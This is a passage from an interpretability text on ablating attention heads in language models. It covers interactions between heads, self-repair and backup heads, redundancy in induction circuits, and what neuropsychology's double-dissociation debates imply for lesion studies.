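How much removing a head lowers a model's score on a task depends on which other heads remain. Removing a head that does important work may not lower the score, because another head does the same work. Two heads that work in sequence can each appear to perform the whole function. Some heads work against the task, so removing them raises the score. To detect these effects, experimenters have to remove heads in combination and measure how later components change.

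### Why single removals mislead

Suppose heads A and B serve a function worth 40 points on a test. If either head can perform it alone, removing A costs nothing, removing B costs nothing, and removing both costs 40 points. If instead A passes its result to B, removing either one costs 40 points, and so does removing both. The interaction between the two heads is the part of the joint loss that the single losses leave unexplained:

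$$I(A,B) = \Delta(\{A,B\}) - \Delta(\{A\}) - \Delta(\{B\}).$$

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (either suffices) | 0 | 0 | 40 | +40 |
| Chain (both needed) | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| Independent contributions | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

Removing heads one at a time misses both of the heads that substitute for each other. It also attributes a total of 80 points to the two heads in the chain, twice the function's actual contribution. Testing the pair together does not help if the experimenter then fits an additive model. A least-squares fit to all four combinations (neither head removed, A, B, both) gives each head a coefficient of 20 points in every row of the table, so the coefficients cannot be used to distinguish the three arrangements.

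The random-group search of Bair and colleagues gives results closer to those of removing one head at a time. Each run removed about 20 of the 1,024 heads, and each head was removed in about two runs, so the chance that at least one run removed a particular pair together was only about 4%. Their regression would usually assign no effect to either substitute head and 40 points to each head in the chain.

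The sign of an interaction also depends on the measurement scale. Suppose that removing either of two unrelated heads halves the model's score, so that it falls from 80% to 40% without one head and to 20% without both. Removing both lowers the score by 60 points, while the separate drops add up to 80. The interaction is therefore −20 points, as if the heads formed a partial chain, even though each has the same proportional effect whether or not the other is present. A score that has already fallen to the level of guessing creates the same illusion. It is therefore worth computing interactions on the log-probability of the right answer as well as on accuracy.

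### Backup heads

The best-known early case of substitution comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the task described earlier, in which Mary and John go to a store and one of them gives something to the other. When John is the giver, his name appears twice and the right ending is "Mary". The intact model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

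When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads began to copy the name. These backup name movers do little copying on such sentences while the name movers are in place, so a map of the intact model would leave them out. Because the backups compensate, judging the name movers only by the damage from removing them would underestimate how much they contribute to the normal computation.

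The replacement value matters here too. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs at this point but removes the information about which name. The backup heads therefore responded to the loss of the name's identity, while the rest of the name movers' usual output stayed in place.

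Later evidence suggests that backup heads may be ordinary name movers that stay inactive in these sentences because an earlier head has already moved the name. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that on more general text, backup heads sometimes move names in the intact model too. They also start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally receive.

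### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a much larger model, with seven billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each prompt they replaced the output of one attention layer with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They then measured how much every later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. (A logit is the score a token receives before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.)

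For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less harm than the loss of its direct contribution alone would cause, even though removal can also disrupt later layers. In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, removing an attention layer caused layer 20 to contribute substantially more than before, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

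Some of the compensation had a different source. Late MLP layers often lowered the logit of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the answer was gone. A toy model shows how the two cases differ. Let a component write $x$, which normally equals the input signal $u$, and let a later component add $f$, so that the output is $y = x + f(x,u)$. Then consider

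$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}.$$

Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases. Under erasure, $y$ was already zero because the later component cancelled everything, while under self-repair, $y$ stays at $u$ because the later component supplies the missing signal. In real layers, both the cancellation and the repair are only partial.

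At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that contributed 1.0 directly would lower the logit by only about 0.3. Most of the compensation came from other attention layers when an early layer was removed, but almost all of it came from MLPs when layer 23 of 32 was removed.

These figures come from whole attention layers and one kind of prompt, so they do not show how well a model makes up for a few lost heads. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout. But the seven-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout and compensated anyway, so dropout is not necessary for the effect, though it may still strengthen it in models like GPT-2.

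### Measuring self-repair for a single head

Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads and measured the effect on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B. Their measure compares the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's own direct effect on it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

Both changes are the ablated value minus the original one. Take a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token. Resample ablation inserts its output from unrelated text, which adds about zero to that logit, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. Suppose it falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is then

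$$-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3,$$

and later components have made up 60% of the loss. If the logit had fallen by 0.7, the result would be −0.2, which means that later components added to the damage. If it had risen by 0.1, the result would be 0.6, and the model would have overcorrected.

The measure suits heads that write directly to the output. An early head that works mainly through later heads might have a direct effect of only 0.05, yet removing it could cause a drop of 1.5. Its self-repair would then be −1.45. This negative value would reflect the loss of the head's normal indirect effect, though it could be mistaken for breakage.

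For each head, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, leaving a small but noticeable drop on average. It was also erratic, since the same head could go almost unrepaired on one token and be overcorrected on another. For some heads, the direct effect did not predict the loss at all.

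Incomplete repair is less of a problem for finding critical heads than for measuring their effects. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components have far larger effects than the rest, so even a large fractional reduction in those effects would rarely change which components rank highest, though it could change which borderline heads are included. If removing a head already halves a score, compensation is a reason to suspect that the head normally contributes more than the measured drop.

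### Three ways to recover a lost contribution

Self-repair need not mean that another component performs the lost function. Part of it comes from the last normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. If a head's removal shortens the stream, the divisor falls to $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. When nothing else responds, the new logit is the old logit plus the change in direct effect, all multiplied by $S/S'$. The total change is therefore

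$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21, and the measured self-repair is 0.29, almost the same as in the earlier example, even though no other head or MLP has changed its output.

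Ablating a head often shortens the stream because the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, particularly when several components favour the same token. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens examined under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing can therefore create apparent compensation that other replacements would reduce. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough figure, that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Their list of key findings instead gives 30% as a share of the self-repair.

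A second source is what they call anti-erasure, the single-neuron version of the MLP behaviour that McGrath and colleagues saw. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensate most vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

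The remaining possibility is that other heads take over the removed head's function, as the backup name movers do. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this happens because many layers correct the remaining errors in the residual stream's current estimate of the final answer. If an early head doesn't perform its function, a later head with the same ability does. As evidence, they tripled a head's output and added it to that head's own input. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, as if the stream already indicated that its function had been performed. They also give evidence against the idea, including an informal observation that induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair.

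Only a takeover shows that the model has a second way to perform the function. To identify one, an experimenter can compare each later component's direct effect before and after the removal. A takeover raises a contribution that was small or positive, while anti-erasure weakens one that was negative. The experimenter can also hold the normalisation divisor at its original value, which removes normalisation's contribution to the repair. If most of the repair then disappears, it is not evidence of a backup.

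It is still unclear why models compensate at all. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, so models that tolerate such failures do better. That would explain why models have a useful safety margin, but normalisation and anti-erasure could produce much of the measured compensation without providing one.

### A community of heads that supports copying

Compensation is one form of redundancy. Several heads may also share a function from the start, each contributing in the intact model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied this kind of sharing for in-context copying, the ability to continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. It first grouped heads by their weights, without running the model on any task. For a head that writes through matrix $W$ and a later head that reads through matrix $R$, the strength of the connection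 is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $C$ is zero if the later head reads none of the directions into which the earlier one writes. For two heads with random orientation in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 coordinates, $C$ would be about 0.04.

A standard clustering algorithm then divided the most strongly connected heads of GPT-2 small into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained the model's five strongest induction heads. The grouping used only weights, not the damage caused by removing heads, so it avoids much of the bias in a search for the largest drop.

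To measure copying, the study gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat of them. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, but a model that copies can predict the repeat. The gain from copying is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second:

$$G = \bar{\ell}_{\text{first}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{second}}.$$

The table shows what percentage of this gain disappeared when the study replaced heads' outputs with their averages. A value above 100 means the model predicted the repeat less well than the original.

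| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without its induction heads | Whole community | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
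| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

Removing five induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, depending on the model. The 63.7% comes from GPT-Neo-125M, where removing 32 random heads from outside the community destroyed just as much. The study therefore treats that model as a caveat and not as evidence. The range for the other models is 3.6% to 60.8%.

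The other controls also differ in quality. In GPT-2 large, the community contains a quarter of the model's heads, and removing random sets of the same size does noticeable harm. Removing the community raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 120, so the model has broken down generally. For Pythia-2.8B, the layer-matched control shares half its heads with the community. GPT-2 small and medium give the cleanest results. In both, removing matched random sets destroyed about 2% or 3% of the gain, and removing the community left the loss on the first block almost unchanged.

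In GPT-2 small, the study also removed parts of the community separately. Removing a head that attends to the previous token, and appears to supply the induction heads with what they need, destroyed only 1.9% of the gain. Removing the community's 24 other non-induction heads destroyed 13.5%, less than the loss from one of the five random control sets. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%. This exceeds the sum of the two separate losses by about 57 points, a positive interaction of the kind expected when components can substitute for each other. Other heads in the group can probably pass on information about the previous token when the main head is missing.

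Dividing the community differently gives the opposite sign. Removing the five induction heads destroyed 60.8%, and removing the remaining 25 destroyed 72.9%. These losses sum to 133.7%, but removing both groups together destroyed only 94.7%, an interaction of −39 points. Part of this is unavoidable, because the joint loss cannot be much more than 100%. We would also expect a negative interaction if the 25 heads prepare information that the induction heads use. The same community thus behaves as a set of substitutes or as a chain depending on how the experimenter divides it, so a single label such as "redundant" describes it poorly.

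Removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed 60.8% of the gain in GPT-2 small but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* attributes the smaller loss to compensation in the larger model. But GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small, and may have more than five good induction heads, all of them active in the intact model. We could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the remaining induction heads contribute more after the removal, but the study measured the gain and the losses, not the change in each remaining head. Under either explanation, anyone who tested only those five heads in GPT-2 medium would wrongly conclude that induction heads hardly matter for copying.

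MLPs contribute to copying too, though less. Removing the 100 neurons most strongly connected to GPT-2 small's induction heads reduced the gain by under 1%, and removing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5%. Removing matched random sets reduced it by about 0.1%.

### A function in a shared direction

A function can be spread across many heads but confined to a few directions of the residual stream, because many heads can write to the same directions. Suppose 30 heads each add an equal share of a signal along one direction. Removing five of them leaves 83% of the signal, but deleting the direction removes all of it.

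To look for such directions, the communication-map study pooled the weights of all the heads and embeddings, found the ten directions through which they read and write most, and chose the two most closely tied to a token's position in the text. It stacked these as the columns of a matrix $V$ and removed them from the stream at every layer and before the output:

$$x \;\to\; x - VV^{\top}x.$$

Deleting the two directions from the residual stream destroyed between 82% and 96% of the copying gain in six models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. Deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. In Pythia-6.9B, two directions make up 0.05% of the stream's width.

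But the deletion also damaged ordinary language modelling. In the three Pythia models, the loss on ordinary text rose by 8.1 to 9.7 nats, which multiplies perplexity by several thousand or more. Copying was very unlikely to survive so much general damage. The evidence is better for GPT-2 small, where the loss on the first block of random tokens rose only from 12.56 to 12.84 while the loss on the repeat rose from 0.25 to 11.89. Even there, deleting the directions raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, whereas removing the 30-head community raised it by only 0.51 and destroyed slightly more of the copying gain. About a nat of the damage from deleting the directions therefore seems unrelated to copying.

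The directions may carry a supporting signal: information about position, which an induction head needs to find what it should copy. The study chose these directions for their connection to position. When it instead chose the two directions in Pythia-160M with the strongest overall connections, regardless of their relation to position, the intervention destroyed only 46% of the gain, compared with 96%. Many other functions also depend on word order, which would explain the broad damage.

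The deletion method is another reason for doubt, because projecting out a direction sets its value to zero, which removes any constant in that direction as well as the variation. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the deleted directions lies close to the plane of the two coordinates with the largest values, and zeroing such values can wreck a model. Replacing the values in the chosen plane with their averages would show how much of the loss comes from missing information. For now, the result makes a shared direction plausible for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large, where the side effects are smallest. In the Pythia models, general breakdown could account for most of the effect.

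### Do larger models tolerate removal better?

Larger models have more heads, so each one might matter less. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, compared two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters, on words with several meanings, such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured how much each model's vectors for the same word differed between two such phrases, and how much of the variation in human judgements of relatedness those differences explained ($R^2$).

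They looked for heads that attend from the noun to the word that settles its meaning, and set those heads' query and key matrices to zero. A head's attention then no longer depends on content, but the head still copies something, so this is milder than removing its output. As controls, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

In the 14M model, disabling the chosen heads lowered $R^2$ by 0.03 more than disabling the controls did. The intact model's final $R^2$ was 0.15. In the 410M model, which had a final $R^2$ of 0.524 when intact, the extra drop was 0.001, and there was none in the layer that performed best. Rivière and Trott describe the difference between the models as about thirtyfold and suggest that heads in the larger model may overlap in function.

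The comparison doesn't establish the overlap. The 410M model has 16 times as many heads as the 14M model, so one head is a much smaller share of the total. The 14M figure also appears to come from that model's best layer, while the 410M figure is an average over layers. A better test of redundancy would disable the same share of heads in both models and measure pairs as well as single heads.

In the 410M model, some heads attended to the informative word even when Rivière and Trott moved it further away or changed its part of speech. The heads in the 14M model mostly failed these tests. Yet disabling the heads with the more general behaviour did less harm, which counts against choosing heads by their attention patterns alone. The role of a head also shifted during training. In the 14M model, disabling one head did more harm early on and disabling its neighbour did more later, as if the second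 had taken over the first one's role.

### Heads whose removal helps

Removing a head can also raise a score. The increase in a small model's arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%, mentioned earlier, came from a search by Nguyen and colleagues. They removed each head in turn on one set of examples, selected the ten whose removal gave the best results, and tried all 175 combinations of up to three of them. They then measured the best combination on separate examples, to avoid mistaking a lucky selection for a real gain.

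The search covered four tasks on three models of about three billion parameters each. The chosen removal raised the score in all 12 cases, by a median of 2.1 points. The largest gain was 13.1 points for SmolLM3 on arithmetic, a net gain of 131 correct answers out of 1,000, which is unlikely to be chance. Llama 3.2 3B gained 6.3 points on arithmetic and 5.2 on programming. SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points on programming could easily be chance, since it amounts to only eight more correct answers out of 500.

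Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on competing tasks. They analyse a small attention model with three heads, trained on two tasks that share an input $U$, which is 1 or −1. Task A should ignore $U$. Task B should add $aU$ to its answer. The model must use one coefficient $k$ for both tasks, so its average squared error from this source is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}k^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(k-a)^2,$$

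which is smallest at $k = a/2$. If $a$ is 4, the trained model uses $k = 2$ and has an error of 4 on each task. They prove that, under their assumptions, gradient descent from small random weights concentrates this compromise in a particular head. Removing that head sets $k$ to zero. The error on task A then falls to zero, while the error on task B rises to 16, and the average doubles from 4 to 8. Training has reached the best compromise for the two tasks together, and removing the head still improves one of them.

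This shows that competition can make removing heads beneficial, but Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this happens in real language models. If competition is the cause, some other task should get worse, which could be checked by running a broad set of tasks on the improved model. Alternatively, the removed heads may have encouraged an answer format that the scoring program rejects, or they may resemble two heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which make the correct name less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that such heads reduce the penalty for confident mistakes.

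Competition between heads can also distort a search for removals that harm performance. If a set includes a head that works against the task, removing that head can hide part of the damage from removing the others. In Bair and colleagues' swearing results, removing five heads eliminated fewer swear words than removing four. With only 12 prompts, this may be noise. If it isn't, the fifth head was suppressing swearing and doesn't belong on the list of swearing heads.

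### Testing a small set for interactions

Once a search has found five heads, testing every combination of them takes only 32 evaluations, including the intact model and the removal of all five. This is far fewer than the 1,024 evaluations needed to search Llama 3.1 8B one head at a time, and the results show how each pair of the five heads interacts.

When Bair and colleagues removed the five mathematics heads cumulatively, the fifth added 8.8 points of damage and the second only 2.6, although the search had ranked the fifth lower. If removing the fifth head alone does about nine points of damage, the search misranked it. If removing it alone does no damage, it probably backs up one of the other four. These results would lead to quite different accounts of how the model does mathematics, and the cumulative figures are compatible with both.

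Pairs within the chosen set cannot reveal backups outside it. To find those, the experimenter can keep the chosen set $S$ out of the model and remove each remaining head $h$ in turn, measuring the additional loss

$$\Delta(h \mid S) = \Delta(S \cup \{h\}) - \Delta(S).$$

If removing a head lowers the score only a little in the intact model but much more when $S$ is also removed, that head may be a backup for $S$. The test fails if removing $S$ alone already reduces the score to chance, because any further loss would be hidden. In that case, it is better to remove only one or two of the heads in $S$, or to scale down their outputs.

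Interactions are noisier than single losses because each one combines four measured scores. On the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the four errors were independent, the interaction's standard error would be about 2.8 points, so an interaction of 3 or 4 points could easily be noise. Using the same problems in all four runs usually reduces the error, and comparing the answers problem by problem shows by how much.

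## What selective damage can and cannot prove

Even when an ablation passes every check described so far, it may be unclear which function the model has lost. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when a brain injury takes away one ability and spares another, and they have argued since the 1950s about what such cases prove.

### From damage to function

In a single dissociation, damage harms one task and spares another. For example, removing the five mathematics heads of Llama 3.1 8B lowers mathematics scores far more than scores on general benchmarks. The two tasks may rely on different parts of the model, or the damage may affect one more because it is harder. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. We would not infer that the brain has a separate system for rare words, since reading them may just demand more of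 the same system. The psychologist Karl Lashley reported a similar pattern in rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any location, seriously disrupted their running of a complex maze, but they could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%.

In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a double dissociation, which requires two patients with damage in different places. Of two tasks, one patient fails only task I and the other fails only task II. If task II were simply harder, the first patient should fail it too. A well-known pair of patients comes from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could still repeat a short list of digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Psychologists had believed that information reaches long-term memory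 through short-term memory, and KF's case counted against that model.

The results of Bair and colleagues also show a double dissociation. Without its mathematics heads, Llama 3.1 8B scores 25.1% on plain arithmetic and 78.5% on HellaSwag, the test of likely continuations. Without head 31 in layer 0, it scores 82.7% on arithmetic and 46.9% on HellaSwag. Both removals start from the same model, so the comparison avoids the assumption neuropsychologists must make that all healthy minds have the same components.

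For this argument to work, we have to compare the two patients on each task, not just the two tasks within each patient. Suppose both tasks depend on a single resource. Mild damage leaves patient A with 95% on task I and 70% on task II, while severe damage leaves patient B with 20% and 40%. A is better at task I and B is better at task II, but one damaged system can explain both patterns. Now let $f_{\text{I}}(r)$ and $f_{\text{II}}(r)$ be the scores on the two tasks when an amount $r$ of the resource remains, and assume that neither score falls as $r$ rises. Then

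$$f_{\text{I}}(r_A) > f_{\text{I}}(r_B) \;\Rightarrow\; r_A > r_B \;\Rightarrow\; f_{\text{II}}(r_A) \ge f_{\text{II}}(r_B).$$

If two tasks depend on a single shared resource and patient A beats patient B at task I, B cannot beat A at task II. Two patients who each beat the other at one task therefore rule out a single shared resource, and the two Llama removals meet this condition.

A double dissociation can have explanations other than separate components for each task. Both tasks may use the same two components, with each task depending more heavily on a different one. The damage may also affect different regions of a continuous system. Two people who are blind in different parts of the visual field form a double dissociation, but nobody would say that each part of the field has its own module. Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports separate components only when they are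 the best explanation of all the evidence. He thinks this is how evidence ordinarily supports a theory, and that neuropsychology has no special rule of inference.

### Do the undamaged parts work as before?

Neuropsychologists who infer normal function from damage usually assume that the undamaged components keep working as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological Inference with an Interactive Brain*, called this the "locality" assumption and argued that it is probably false in general. She compared the conclusions one would draw with and without the assumption for three disorders: a selective loss of knowledge about living things, difficulty disengaging visual attention, and a loss of overt face recognition.

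Some patients can no longer identify animals and plants but can still identify most objects. Under the locality assumption, the simplest conclusion is that the brain stores knowledge of living things separately. But the brain might divide its knowledge into how things look and what they do. If we know animals mainly by their appearance, damage to visual knowledge would affect animals most. And if the two kinds of knowledge normally help activate each other, patients might also struggle to recall what animals do, even though that knowledge is undamaged. Farah judged that dropping the locality assumption led to more plausible conclusions in all three disorders.

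Her critics disagreed about what she had refuted. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) asked in *What Is the Locality Assumption and How Is It Violated?* how her computational models violate locality. Plaut (1994) objected in the title of his reply that distributed models challenge "the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption". *Local Representations Without the Locality Assumption* (1994) argued that many neuropsychologists already shared her doubts, and that one can give up locality without accepting distributed representations.

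Part of the difficulty is that "work as before" can mean two things, which we can separate exactly in a language model. After an ablation, every remaining head and MLP has the same weights and applies the same computation to its input. But that input may have changed, so the output may change too, as it does in self-repair. To infer a head's normal contribution from the size of a loss, an experimenter needs the other outputs to stay the same, or at least needs to know how they changed. Neuropsychologists can rarely measure these changes, but someone studying a language model only has to record the outputs before and after the removal.

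### A double dissociation without separate modules

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, damaged a small neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meaning. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes the network as having 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with layers of ten units between them. Additional "clean-up" units helped it settle on the correct meaning and pronunciation. It learned 40 words, and the concrete words had more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

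Plaut wanted to explain two real patients. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Removing connections from the network's letter units to the next layer mainly harmed its reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly harmed its reading of concrete words. The network thus produced a double dissociation, although no part of it handled only one type of word.

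*Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they made better use of the clean-up connections and depended less on the direct route from the letters. One of the two damaged places carried information from letters to meaning, and the other corrected imprecise meanings. Someone who saw only the scores might wrongly call them the centres for abstract and concrete words.

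Plaut also compared many lesions of equal size and found that their effects varied, which is a problem for studies of single patients. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) reports that in a network with a single mechanism, apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve of performance. A researcher who ablates each of 1,024 heads and reports only the two most lopsided results could mistake such tails for a double dissociation. Plotting every head's effect on both tasks would show whether those two are outliers.

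Bullinaria's reply to Plaut is that the two damaged places did contribute differently to the two types of word, so the disagreement is only over whether to call them "modules". On this view, the lesions correctly revealed a division of labour but left its nature to be discovered. He also warns that very small networks can produce double dissociations that disappear in larger ones. If $c_j$ is what unit $j$ contributes to an output, its share of the total is

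$$C_j = \frac{c_j}{\sum_k c_k}.$$

A hidden unit's contribution to an output can be positive or negative, so one unit's share of the total may exceed 1. In Bullinaria's network with 30 hidden units, many units had shares above 1, and removing one of them could change the output drastically. With 100 hidden units, very few shares were that large. Even in a large model, one attention head may supply most of a signal, so removing it may also cause a selective loss.

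Other researchers defend the study of damage without treating double dissociation as proof. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) argue that damage still gives useful evidence about models with blurred boundaries between components, using two models of spelling as examples. Chater denies that double dissociation is a generally reliable way to uncover cognitive structure, but points out that even a single dissociation can challenge a specific theory. For example, some patients can read familiar words but not invented ones, which is hard to explain with certain network models of reading. A selective loss may therefore be more useful for testing an existing account of a function than for discovering one.

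### Lesions in a simulated microprocessor

We usually don't know in advance how a brain or language model works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, running three early video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They damaged each of its 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame.

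Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. The remaining transistors, about 45% of the total, could fail without stopping any game. By the usual reasoning, a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong and another necessary only for Space Invaders would form a double dissociation. But Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", because no transistor is specialised for a game. Each helps carry out a simple operation, such as addition, which one game may need before its first frame and another may not. They expect the pattern not to generalise to other games.

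"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" notes that the effects of its lesions would have been easier to interpret if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, or if the researchers had controlled exactly which code it ran. The result therefore counts mainly against lesion studies that use complex tasks, and a video game is a very complex task for a transistor. GSM8K may be similarly complex for an attention head, since solving a word problem involves reading, planning, calculating and writing.

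The size of the damaged part also matters. Brown (2014), in *The Tale of the Neuroscientists and the Computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. In those with a specific display problem, the damage overlaps on the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how the card works. Jonas and Kording likewise accept that removing a whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions. But lesions need not reveal modules even in a system that has them, a conclusion that *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* draws from systematic damage to a simple electrical system.

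### What the mathematics heads do

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already studied head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, the two heads whose removal causes most of the mathematics loss in Llama 3.1 8B. Bair and colleagues report that the earlier study found that head 21 tends to attend to the first operand (47 in "47 + 25") and head 13 to the second (25). These roles are much narrower than "mathematics".

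Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, found a similar division of labour. Some important heads attended to the numbers and others to symbols and words for the operation, such as "+" or "plus". Both kinds paid little attention to anything else. At the layers where the number heads appear, the input to the MLPs became more similar to the operands. Zhang and colleagues infer that these heads collect the operands and pass them to the MLPs. Nikankin and colleagues classify individual MLP neurons by the simple rules they follow, such as raising the scores of answers within a certain range.

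Together, these findings suggest that the heads fetch the numbers and the MLPs combine them. If so, removing head 21 could make the model fail at addition even though the MLPs that add are intact. Suppose the first operand is equally likely to be any of 100 numbers. A model that adds perfectly but has no information about that operand will be right at most 1% of the time, so its score will look just like that of a model that cannot add.

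Word problems can make a narrow loss look even larger. A model that gets each step right independently with probability $p$, and never recovers from a mistake, solves an $n$-step problem with probability $p^n$. With five steps, lowering $p$ from 0.97 to 0.85 lowers the success rate from 86% to 44%. A 12-point loss on single calculations becomes a 42-point loss on the benchmark, even if the model reads and plans as well as before.

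This account is still incomplete. An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not what it copies or how later layers use it. The heads might also fetch numbers for tasks other than arithmetic, such as finding a date in a passage, and the general benchmarks may seldom test this. The label "mathematics" would then be inaccurate, because the heads would handle only one part of mathematics and would also serve other tasks. The two heads also don't do all the fetching and preparing. Nikankin and colleagues also gave a specific role in arithmetic to head 2 in layer 2, which was not among the top five in any of Bair and colleagues' seven mathematics and arithmetic searches.

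### A loss of knowledge or of a test format

In Llama 3.2 3B, removing head 14 in layer 0 makes the model appear to lose most of its knowledge. Removing head 23 in the same layer, one of the universal heads, causes a very different pattern of losses. The table gives the scores after each removal, calculated from the changes Bair and colleagues report.

| Test | Intact | Without head 14 | Without head 23 |
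|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 60.4 | 23.7 | 60.1 |
| Hazardous biology | 64.5 | 23.4 | 63.9 |
| Hazardous chemistry | 45.1 | 24.8 | 44.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 40.7 | 25.6 | 39.4 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 46.4 | 46.8 | 44.7 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 70.5 | 69.0 | 32.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 78.4 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| MBPP (programs) | 46.2 | 45.4 | 11.4 |
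| HumanEval (programs) | 51.2 | 50.6 | 47.5 |

MMLU and HellaSwag form a clear double dissociation. The other tests cast doubt on both conclusions that these two alone might suggest: that head 14 serves knowledge and that head 23 serves common sense. ARC Challenge also requires knowledge, but its score rises slightly without head 14. Difficulty doesn't explain this, because the intact model scores lower on ARC than on MMLU.

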